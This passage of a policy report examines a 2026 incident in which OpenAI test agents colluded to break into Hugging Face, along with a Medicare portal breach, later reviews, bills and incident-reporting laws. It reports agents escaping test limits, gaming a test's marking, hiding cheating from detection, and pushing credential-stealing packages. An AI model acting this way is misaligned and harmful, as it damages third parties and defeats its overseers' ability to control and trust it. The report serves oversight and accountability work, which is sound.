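OpenAI also didn't know at first that it was responsible. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer, to find out whether the attack had affected its own data. An OpenAI security alert on 19 July led staff to the agents, and the next day they connected the agents to the attack. OpenAI (2026) announced its responsibility on 21 July, eight days after the attack ended.

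AI executives wanted more detail. Fortune (2026) reported that on 24 July OpenAI promised a technical report after a review with outside advisers, overseen by its own Safety and Security Committee, but gave no date for it. IT Pro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI to release the details of the attack and provide $100 million worth of computing for cyber defence. At the end of the month, Hugging Face published a 23-page technical account, and OpenAI added seven bullet points to its statement (Forlini, 2026).

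Others wanted the government to investigate. On 30 July the lobby group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) led a letter asking President Trump for an investigation supported by independent auditors. A day later the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen published an open letter, *Congress Must Investigate the OpenAI–Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026). On 10 August more than two dozen members of the House of Representatives, led by the Texas Democrat Greg Casar (2026), sent OpenAI 23 questions and asked it to publish the logs. Bills to create a federal investigator followed, but the first full reports came from OpenAI and its invited reviewers, both on 26 August.

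### The terms of the invitation

The reviewers came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, set out the terms they agreed with OpenAI on 29 July:

- **People:** two METR staff members and Redwood's chief scientist.
- **Time:** six days at OpenAI's offices, spread over three visits that ended on 16 August.
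- **Period covered:** 26 June to 13 July, which OpenAI chose.
- **Questions:** seven, including one that OpenAI added, about whether the test itself had contributed to the behaviour.
- **Records:** about 1.2 million entries from the agents' messages to one another, and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. They also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers.
- **Publication:** the reviewers could describe the scope and general terms of their work. OpenAI could redact any other information that wasn't already public.
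- **Payment:** none, though OpenAI gave them about $400,000 worth of free use of its models for the analysis.

Forlini reported that OpenAI had asked the reviewers to look only at 7 to 13 July. The agreed period was longer, but nearly all the records they saw dated from 7 July or later, so Forlini's account was close to accurate in practice.

The reviewers had good access during that week. On their first two visits they worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. When they told OpenAI that this set was incomplete, it invited them back and supplied 1,196 transcripts from a broader search. Wijk and colleagues estimate that they received a little over 90% of the relevant activity. But they couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves or question the main model, which OpenAI had shut down and encrypted after the attack. If OpenAI had refused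 to supply the extra transcripts, the reviewers could only have said so in their report.

More than a thousand transcripts, many of them millions of words long, were too much for three people to read, so the reviewers gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. That OpenAI model had taken part in the attack, though it accounted for only about 5% of the agents involved. One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and the reviewers didn't notice for some time. They also wrote that they couldn't rule out that the model had deliberately misled them. Their findings on the main events are probably sound, since they checked many of them by hand and against the agents' own messages, but the smaller anecdotes deserve more caution.

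Safety filters on commercial AI models also hindered both investigations, because the filters can't distinguish studying an attack from planning one. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a model it could run on its own computers. The METR and Redwood reviewers needed OpenAI to lift the filters for them. A public investigation board would have to keep a capable model of its own or ask the company under investigation for one.

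### What each account added

The Hugging Face report had the advantage of coming from the victim's own records, which OpenAI did not control. According to the report, Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July, and the transcripts from OpenAI's side supported that date.

Wijk and colleagues found that the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was marked, not to get its answers, as OpenAI had first stated. The agents could already produce the answers, but they wrongly believed that the marking would catch them. A developer who relied on OpenAI's first statement might have tried to prevent a repeat only by guarding its test answers more carefully. The reviewers also found that about 1,200 agents were in contact with one another and that some 700 of them joined the attack.

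OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary of its technical report, gives the most useful explanation of why the agents went so far. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. The worst behaviour came from agents with very large reasoning budgets and no acceptable way to give up. Other developers could act on this immediately by removing tasks that may be impossible or by letting agents report that they are stuck. The NTSB's finding about the one-second braking delay in Uber's test car offers the same kind of lesson.

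The accounts also divided the subject in a way that suited OpenAI, in effect leaving the company to investigate its own conduct while independent people investigated the agents. An internal team had seen some of the forbidden behaviour in late May. The leaders who handled a security incident on 5 July didn't grasp its significance, and the tests resumed. Between 13 and 19 July the agents also broke further into OpenAI's network. The terms for METR and Redwood excluded the company's safeguards, its handling of the incident and its planned repairs, so the only outsiders who could examine these matters were the security firm CrowdStrike and other advisers whom OpenAI had engaged. In the Tempe case, by contrast, the NTSB examined Uber's decisions as well as its software.

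### What OpenAI still hasn't handed over

OpenAI answered the members of Congress on 31 August, a week late. On 2 September Casar (2026) called the reply "insufficient" and listed what was missing:

- the logs;
- the instructions and scoring incentives that OpenAI gave the agents;
- the number of times its models had reached the internet without permission during training or tests;
- the number of times in the past year that a model used inside the company had exceeded its limits, and how many of those cases OpenAI had disclosed;
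- whether OpenAI had told law enforcement or any other government agency about the attack.

Casar also dismissed the outside review as six days of supervised access for "hand-picked investigators". His criticism is fair about who chose them and about the dates, but it understates the records they saw. Forlini had also noticed the missing instructions, and OpenAI did not respond to a request for comment about them. Anthropic, which had disclosed its own security lapses, also kept its logs private, according to Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026).

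OpenAI has a reasonable case for withholding the raw logs from the public, since they presumably contain working attacks and other companies' credentials. But it also hasn't published how many times its models exceeded their limits, and that number wouldn't help anyone break into a computer.

Members of Congress can ask such questions by letter, but nobody has to answer. Casar's party was in the minority, so he couldn't issue a subpoena. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, was better placed when he opened a Senate inquiry on 10 September, first reported in *Scoop* (Solender and Curi, 2026). He gave OpenAI until 1 October to answer 16 questions and called it reckless that testing had continued after the company detected the behaviour, according to *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* (Stanciuc, 2026). The logs may still come out through Iowa's suit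 against OpenAI, which includes a claim about its testing of agents and gives the state a right to discovery.

Some of what the public knows came from employees. Nolan (2026) reports that OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki site earlier in the year, and that OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters published the story. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known about the hijacking for weeks. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that twenty House Democrats asked Sam Altman in late October to protect whistleblowers and to maintain a pause on OpenAI's models until independent oversight existed. Their letter followed the firing of safety researchers.

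### The Medicare portal

Hugging Face at least knew that somebody had broken in. Services Australia, the agency that runs the country's public health insurance, Medicare, did not.

Early on 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent doing research on medical spending broke into the agency's Medicare statistics portal and retrieved both public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from almost 100 pages of emails and texts tabled in the Australian parliament:

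| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach, after a review of past agent activity |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address that Services Australia keeps for tip-offs from the public |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff find the email in a daily check, almost 36 hours later |
| 15 September | They confirm that the portal had the weakness OpenAI described |
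| About 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach |

OpenAI said in its email that it had found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records or personal information. Australian officials could test the weakness themselves, but they relied heavily on OpenAI to learn what the agent had done with it.

The government lost nine days through slow handling, but OpenAI took 83 days to tell anyone about the Medicare breach and knew about it for the last 29. The METR and Redwood reviewers made their last visit to OpenAI for the Hugging Face review on 15 and 16 August, just after the security team had recorded the breach, but their terms excluded the question of whether the July attack belonged to a wider pattern. On 31 August OpenAI acknowledged to Casar, in a footnote, that there had been earlier activity in May and June, but it didn't describe or count the cases. It emailed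 Services Australia ten days later.

*Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'* (Kobie, 2026) reports that Anthony Albanese and his officials were angry about the delay. In early October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary committee (White, *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*).

Albanese had also ordered a review, which his department, Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C), ran with the country's security and AI agencies. PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* deals mainly with the government's own readiness and isn't an investigation of OpenAI like the NTSB's investigation of Uber. The government accepted all 18 recommendations on 10 November. One of them, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare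 Breach* (2026), is to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", and others include options for a new offence of failing to prevent such incidents. The government also plans a dedicated AI regulator and large penalties, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

A reporting deadline would address the 29 days after OpenAI found the breach in its own records, but it would do less about the 54 days before that.

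### Assessors inside the companies

Since the summer, Anthropic and OpenAI have both given outsiders continuing access, so that someone independent is already there when something goes wrong. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October 2026, that six METR staff members had access much like an employee's. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in mid-November, covers agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which all test or study AI models.

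| | August review at OpenAI | METR at Anthropic | Embedded assessors at OpenAI | NTSB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the investigators | OpenAI | Anthropic | OpenAI | The NTSB |
| Access | Records that OpenAI supplied, over six days | Like an employee's, for six people | Within a scope agreed with each group | Whatever the parties share or a subpoena can reach |
| Company's control over publication | Could redact any non-public information | No veto, but can require narrow redactions | Can redact confidential information and ask for delays | Can submit proposed conclusions |

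Anthropic's terms are stronger than OpenAI's, at least for METR. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI limits each group to an agreed scope, which could repeat the main weakness of the August review, whose questions did not cover the company's own decisions.

Anthropic compares the METR staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, which is only partly right. METR can tell the public much more than bank examiners, who normally have to keep their findings confidential. But unlike bank examiners, METR has no legal right to stay at the company it examines.

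### The case for invitation

As the newsletter Platformer noted, OpenAI didn't have to publish this much. The companies can argue that outsiders got access quickly because nobody had to fight for it. METR and Redwood published 44 days after the attack ended, while the NTSB took 23 months to report on Walter Huang's crash. The review was faster partly because it was limited to seven questions, while the NTSB had set itself no such limit. But a court fight over a subpoena could easily have taken longer than the whole review.

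Their second argument is that companies disclose more when disclosure doesn't lead to punishment. Nine days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic reported similar incidents in its own security tests, according to MeriTalk. OpenAI's announcement had probably prompted at least some of Anthropic's search for them. OpenAI also reported the software flaws its agents had exploited to the software's maker. The maker fixed the flaw that had let the agents onto the internet, which protects every other customer. Even the Medicare breach, which the victim hadn't noticed, came to light because OpenAI reviewed its own records.

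The best evidence that investigation by invitation reduces independence comes from the reviewers themselves. Wijk and colleagues wrote that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their conclusions, and they deserve credit for disclosing the influence. But they face the same pressure as arbitrators who depend on companies for their next case. METR takes no fees for this work, but it needs access to do it, and it now depends on both Anthropic and OpenAI for that access.

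Cooperation and compulsion are also less opposed than the companies' case implies. Boeing and Uber cooperated with the NTSB knowing that it could subpoena them and that the law would keep its conclusions out of the victims' lawsuits. OpenAI's reviewers could not compel cooperation or offer that legal protection.

Lessons also spread less widely when nobody is responsible for passing them on. No public body tracks what is done in response to the two reports of 26 August, the way the NTSB tracks responses to its recommendations. OpenAI has promised stronger isolation for its tests, more monitoring of its models' reasoning and stricter alignment requirements. The August reviewers' terms did not cover checking those promises, but the embedded assessors could do it if their agreed scope allows.

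An assessor who found another Medicare breach would also need the right to warn the affected agency directly, as well as to publish. Services Australia needed a phone call in August, and a report that OpenAI could redact or ask to delay would have been a poor substitute.

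## Review boards for cyber and AI incidents

The US government dismissed the members of the Cyber Safety Review Board (CSRB), its only public board for investigating serious hacks, eighteen months before the Hugging Face breach. President Joe Biden had ordered the board's creation in May 2021, after Russian hackers used software from the Texas company SolarWinds to get into at least nine federal agencies. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) launched it in February 2022.

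The CSRB followed the NTSB's model of explaining incidents without punishing anyone, but it had no subpoena power, so companies could refuse to take part. Its roughly 15 members included federal officials and security executives who kept their industry jobs, such as its first deputy chair, Heather Adkins of Google. Because the board was based on an executive order, a president could end it without Congress's approval.

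The Cyber Safety Review Board's first two reports covered a flaw in Log4j, free software used in thousands of products, and Lapsus$, a loose group of hackers that included teenagers. Its third report, on Microsoft, is the best evidence of what such a board can do.

### The stolen key

In May 2023 hackers linked to the Chinese government began reading mail on Exchange Online, Microsoft's cloud email service. They got into the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, and the US ambassador to China, Nicholas Burns. They took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

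Exchange Online lets in anyone who presents a valid token, a digital pass that Microsoft signs with a secret key. The hackers had one of those keys, so they could sign their own passes. Microsoft created the key in 2016 and should have retired it in 2021. It still worked in 2023 because Microsoft had stopped replacing such keys by hand after the process caused an outage, and had no automatic process. The key was meant only for consumer accounts, but a software error let passes signed with it open the mailboxes of businesses and governments.

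The State Department, not Microsoft, detected the intrusion on 15 June, because its staff had written an alert that used a detailed kind of log. Microsoft sold that log only with its more expensive licences, so many other victims could not have seen the intrusion.

The board took up the case in August 2023 and published its report the following April. It gathered interviews and data from 20 organisations and experts. Microsoft cooperated, and the board compared the company's practices with those of Google, Amazon and Oracle. It concluded that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred", blamed a series of avoidable errors, and called Microsoft's security culture inadequate. It made 25 recommendations to Microsoft, other cloud companies and the government.

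Those causal findings come close to findings of fault. A lawyer in a negligence trial would present much the same comparison with competitors to show what a careful company does. The CSRB could make the comparison because Microsoft's competitors answered its questions. A plaintiff would have had to fight over subpoenas to get the same answers.

The board also corrected the public record. In September 2023, Microsoft announced that the key had probably leaked through a crash file, a copy of a failing system's memory that staff had moved to a less secure network. Microsoft later could not find a crash file that contained the key, but it did not change the announcement until March 2024, after the board had repeatedly asked about it. The board could not determine how the hackers got the key, and a subpoena would not have helped, because Microsoft no longer had the logs that might have shown this.

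### What Microsoft changed

Microsoft had begun its Secure Future Initiative, a security programme, in November 2023, so the board wasn't responsible for all the changes that followed. But in May 2024, a month after the report, the company expanded the programme to include the board's recommendations and tied part of its senior executives' pay to security goals. In June its president, Brad Smith, told a House committee that Microsoft accepted responsibility for every problem in the report. By September the company was replacing its signing keys automatically and storing them in specialised hardware.

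The link between finding and repair is clearer here than in the lawsuits against Tesla or OpenAI, because the board named the fault and Microsoft then announced the fix. The board could not order the fix, but Microsoft had an unusually strong reason to listen, since the government that published the report is one of its largest customers. An AI developer that sells mainly to the public might feel less pressure. Nobody has independently checked how much safer Microsoft's customers are, and the board did not last long enough to follow up.

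### Conflicts of interest and a dismissal by memo

Critics objected that the board let companies judge their competitors. Its members included executives from Google, Palo Alto Networks and Verizon, who could learn about a rival's failures or soften criticism of practices they shared. Adkins recused herself from the Microsoft review, and Dmitri Alperovitch, who chairs a think tank, served as acting deputy chair. Recusal deals with the most obvious conflict, but the board loses an expert each time. In January 2024 Tarah Wheeler, who runs a security company, told a Senate committee that full-time investigators should do the work. That seems right, because people with demanding jobs elsewhere can judge evidence others have collected but can't spend months collecting it.

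The Microsoft report is reasonable evidence that industry members don't go easy on one another, but weaker evidence that they don't favour their own employers, because Google stood to gain from the report.

The board's dependence on the executive branch did more damage. Biden's order told it to review the SolarWinds hack first, but it never did. DHS had it review the Log4j vulnerability instead, and officials argued that others had already studied SolarWinds. ProPublica reported in 2024 that a SolarWinds review could have exposed a weakness in Microsoft's software two years before the Exchange intrusion. The review would also have had to examine failures at federal agencies, including DHS, and a DHS official chaired the board.

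In late 2024 the CSRB began reviewing Salt Typhoon, a Chinese operation that had broken into American telephone companies. On 20 January 2025, the day Donald Trump returned to office, the acting head of DHS signed a memo ending the membership of all the department's advisory committees. The review stopped, and the board published nothing about the breaches. The NTSB is better protected because only Congress can close it, although a president can remove its members.

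### An investigator with powers of its own

After METR and Redwood published their review of the Hugging Face breach, Arnold and Llerena, two lawyers at the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a legal research organisation, proposed a permanent federal investigator. In their *Guardian* article of early September 2026, *OpenAI models went rogue. We urgently need a better ‘hugging face’ investigation*, they argued that luck had kept the harm small. Their central complaint, quoted in Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*, is that no agency has "both the mandate and expertise" to establish what happened and how OpenAI behaved. Everyone who had examined the incident had done so with OpenAI's consent.

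They take the NTSB as their model, and their design has four main features:

- **Triggers.** An investigation would open only when a clearly defined event occurs, and it would stay within that event.
- **Evidence.** The investigator could compel documents and testimony, employ people able to examine the AI systems, and bring in outside experts such as METR.
- **Confidentiality.** The law would protect some of the company's confidential information.
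- **Priority.** One agency would go first, so that a company doesn't face several investigations of the same facts.

The limit on scope should make the proposal easier for companies to accept, but it needs to let investigators follow evidence from one event to an earlier one. The METR and Redwood reviewers missed the Medicare breach because their terms kept them from looking for a wider pattern.

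Confidentiality raises a similar problem. OpenAI did not give Congress the instructions and scoring incentives behind its agents' behaviour. If a statute treated those as protected secrets, the investigator could read them but might be unable to publish the cause of the incident. Federal law protects trade secrets that the NTSB receives, but the board was still able to explain that Uber had programmed a one-second delay before hard braking. An AI statute should protect the model's weights and code but let the investigator describe design decisions.

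The NTSB provides a precedent for the priority rule, with an exception worth copying. Its investigations take priority over those of other federal agencies unless the attorney general, after consulting the board's chair, decides that someone may have caused the accident by a deliberate crime, in which case the FBI leads. Breaking into computers is a crime when a person does it on purpose, and Hugging Face reported its breach to law enforcement. Without a rule on who decides which agency leads, prosecutors could claim almost any AI hacking case and keep the evidence secret for years. Congress would also have to decide whether to keep the investigator's conclusions out of lawsuits, as it did for transport accidents.

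### The bills

Several bills before Congress contain parts of this design.

| Bill | What would happen after an incident | Introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber and AI review board bill | A board would review it | November 2026 |
| Secure A.I. Development Act | Anyone could report it, in confidence, to a federal database | 2026 |
| AI Kill Switch Act | The developer would report it to DHS and preserve the records | July 2026 |
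| FRONTIER Act | The developer would report it under a federal rule that replaces state ones | July 2026 |

The bipartisan bill for a review board comes closest to restoring the CSRB. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*, links the bill to a series of technology outages and reports that lawmakers are also proposing safeguards for the government's own AI agents. Creating the board by statute would fix one of the CSRB's weaknesses, because a memo could not abolish it. Without subpoena power and full-time staff, the new board would still have the CSRB's other weaknesses.

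Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, proposes an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards laboratory. Under the U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026), the board would identify which capabilities make a model dangerous and write best practices, but its duties would not include investigating incidents. Its members would come from NIST, the commerce and treasury departments, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency, along with outside experts, some of them from AI companies.

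The bill improves on the CSRB's handling of conflicts of interest. Members would have to publicly disclose their employment and financial ties and abstain from votes that would directly benefit their employers. Anyone who broke the conflict policy would lose their seat.

Reporting to the bill's incident database would be voluntary. NIST would accept reports from companies, public bodies, campaigners and academics, give each incident a single identifier and classify it. The bill defines a safety incident broadly as any event that "materially increases the risk" of an AI system endangering life, health, property or the environment, so near misses would count. But the companies that know most could choose not to report, and nobody would check the reports NIST received. By contrast, developers would have to give the NSA access to a powerful model, including its weights, at least 21 days before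 release, or pay at least $100,000 a day.

The AI Kill Switch Act has the strongest evidence requirements of the group. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026) explains that developers would have to report some kinds of incident to DHS and preserve the evidence for investigators, including the model's weights and its telemetry, the automatic measurements a system sends about its own operation. The bill generally covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing and companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them. Violations could cost $2 million a day, and ignoring an emergency shutdown order could cost $20 million a day.

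A duty to preserve the model addresses a recurring problem in the lawsuits, where the version that caused the harm may be gone before anyone sues. But the bill gives the records to DHS, which dismissed the CSRB and could also order the shutdown. A company that knows its answers may lead to such an order will have its lawyers write them. Congress took the NTSB out of the transport department in 1974 for a related reason.

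The fourth bill, the FRONTIER Act, could reduce reporting as well as add to it. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes it as a plan for audits and transparency reports from the leading developers. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, it would also override state laws on incident reporting. The post points out that this override doesn't depend on the federal duties, so if a court struck down those duties, the state laws would still be overridden. One added sentence making the override depend on the federal duties would fix this.

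According to PYMNTS, Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican who co-sponsored the Kill Switch Act, has a narrower AI Incident Reporting Act, which concerns reports of high-risk incidents to the federal government. He also co-chairs a House caucus on AI safety that began on 19 November with 26 members, seven of them Republicans (Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*).

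None of these bills had become law by early December 2026, and any still pending when this Congress ends on 3 January will have to start again. Johnson (2026), in *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*, reports that at a House hearing on 2 December, Democrats signalled that they would investigate AI companies and push for new rules, while Republicans complained that the government wasn't enforcing existing laws. White, in *US House subcommittee weighs AI policy options amid growing cyber incidents*, inferred from the same hearing that members thought existing law might be enough.

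### What the reporting laws catch

A review board can investigate only the incidents it learns about. Three states already have laws that require reports from developers of the most advanced models. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, New York's RAISE Act applies from January 2027, and Illinois has SB 315. California's threshold is more than 10^26 computing operations used to train a model, according to McGuireWoods' *California's First-in-the-Nation Frontier AI Law Sets Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025).

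All three laws use the same definition of a "critical safety incident", and it has four branches:

1. Someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and a person dies or suffers bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk comes true, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or suffers bodily injury.
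4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, applied the definition to the Hugging Face breach a few days after OpenAI admitted responsibility. Nobody was hurt, so only the fourth branch, which has several conditions, could apply. The agents might have deceived OpenAI, but the public facts didn't show whether they had tried to hide. The breach began in a test, but one designed to measure hacking skills, not to provoke an escape. The hardest condition to meet was that the breach showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. They concluded that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report.

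The METR and Redwood review has since found that the agents were trying to keep their cheating from being detected, which makes the condition about deception much easier to satisfy. But it took an investigation to find this out, and reports are meant to let the government decide whether to investigate. A company shouldn't have to complete the investigation before it knows whether it must send the report.

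Even when SB 53 clearly covers an incident, it produces little information. The developer must say when the incident happened, why the law covers it and whether the company was using the model internally, and must include a "short and plain" description. California can't demand a follow-up, and the public sees only an annual summary.

Article 73 of the European Union's AI Act, one of the Act's two separate reporting duties, requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices, to report serious incidents to national authorities, normally within 15 days and sooner for a death. The article formally applies from 2 August 2026, but the EU has agreed to postpone the rules for high-risk systems until December 2027 at the earliest, so in practice the duty should begin then. In 2025, PYMNTS reported on the European Commission's draft guidelines and reporting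 template for Article 73.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act, which already applies, requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* explains that legislators wrote the definition of a serious incident for finished systems and never adapted it to models. The definition covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Property appears to mean physical objects, which would leave out most hacking. The Commission's guidelines, which don't bind the courts, add serious cybersecurity breaches.

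| Event | California, New York and Illinois | EU, for the most powerful models |
|---|---|---|
| Agents escape a test and hack another company | Arguably not | Probably, on the Commission's reading |
| A foreign government steals a model's weights and nobody is hurt | No | Yes, on the Commission's reading |
| A teenager dies by suicide after months of talking to a chatbot | No | Yes, if the chatbot contributed |
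| A coding agent deletes a customer's live database | No | Probably not |
| An agent escapes its test environment and does no damage | Only if it meets every condition on deception | Unclear |
| An attack carried out with a model's help kills 60 people | Yes | Yes |

The state laws therefore mostly require companies to report disasters that would already be in the news. The European duty is broader. The death of one teenager could trigger it, but only if the company accepts that its chatbot contributed, which OpenAI disputes in the *Raine* case.

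OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to the AI Office. It didn't report an incident in May 2026 in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a public software library, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. It hasn't said whether it reported the Medicare breach. LawAI suspects that uncertainty about the law is part of the reason. Another gap is that the Act covers only models placed on the EU market. An OpenAI model not intended for release did most of the damage at Hugging Face. LawAI thinks the involvement of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was on sale, probably brought the incident within the Act. If only the internal model had taken part, OpenAI might not have had to report the incident.

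Californian officials are already working on a better definition. *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026, cites agents that had worked together to defeat security controls and directs officials to recommend changes to SB 53. On 18 November, his office announced next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026).

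LawAI advises California to list events that anyone can observe, such as the theft of unreleased weights, a model getting around its developer's controls, or an autonomous cyberattack, and to require a report whether or not harm follows. The duty would apply to the company instead of the model, because nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the internal model exceeded the 10^26 threshold. LawAI would also let the state's emergency services office compel records and testimony, examine systems with outside experts and publish findings, and would make developers keep the evidence for five years. These changes would give California an investigator before the federal government has one, though that could be short-lived if Congress passes the FRONTIER Act. Current California law takes a gentler approach to overlap. According to the text on Counsel Stack, a legal database, it lets the state recognise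 federal reporting rules that are at least as strict as its own.

### How far the aviation comparison holds

The most serious difference from investigating an air crash is that investigators of an AI incident have only the evidence the developer recorded. The CSRB never learned how the hackers got Microsoft's key because the logs had expired. But if a developer keeps the weights, instructions and logs, an investigator can run the same model thousands of times under slightly different conditions, which nobody can do with a crashed aircraft. Preserving the weights costs a large developer almost nothing. Keeping users' conversations for years is harder to justify, so the duty to preserve records should begin when an incident comes to light and cover only the relevant ones.

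Small AI failures are much more common than plane crashes. In the weeks before an August event that LawAI helped to host, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Britain's AI Security Institute had all disclosed serious cases of agents escaping their limits. A board that spends a year on each case would cover few of them. Aviation handles its small failures through a separate channel, the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots, controllers and mechanics have sent it confidential reports since 1976, and NASA runs it so that the reports don't go to the regulator. A pilot who reports an accidental violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. The system now receives around 100,000 reports a year.

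ARI's *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database* (2025) proposed a voluntary hub for AI on that model, with government researchers to analyse the reports. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025) lists several research groups that support a national database. LawAI suggests a similar protection in Europe for companies that report. Filing a report helps pilots protect their licences, but engineers who report an employer's failure may lose their jobs. A confidential channel for AI would therefore need to accept reports from individual staff and protect them from both their employers and the regulator. It would complement a review board rather than replace it, because a large number of short reports can show that agents often escape but seldom explain why they do.

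Aviation has hundreds of airlines, whereas only a handful of companies build the most powerful AI models. This should help an investigator, who could learn each company's systems well and would have few companies to persuade to adopt recommendations. But it makes confidentiality harder to protect, because readers could often guess which company an anonymous report describes. Conflicts of interest would also be a worse problem than they were for the CSRB, since there are few neutral experts on the largest models. Full-time staff barred from holding shares in AI companies would address these conflicts better than part-time members who recuse themselves.

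Companies will object that an investigation exposes trade secrets. The Microsoft report suggests that this objection is manageable. Its lessons for cloud companies, that old keys should expire and that a consumer key should not open a government mailbox, could be stated without publishing any of Microsoft's code.

Incidents involving national security are harder to review. The NTSB leaves accidents involving only military aircraft to the armed forces. But an AI developer may supply the same model to the public and the Pentagon, so a flaw found in classified use could also endanger ordinary customers. Warner's bill would give board members top secret clearances and let them meet in private, which would help them understand such a flaw but wouldn't help them tell anyone about it. Arnold and Llerena note that some of the state laws limit what officials may share with the federal government.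 A workable rule would let the investigator immediately send a short confidential warning to every developer whose model has the same weakness, and publish the explanation after they fix it.
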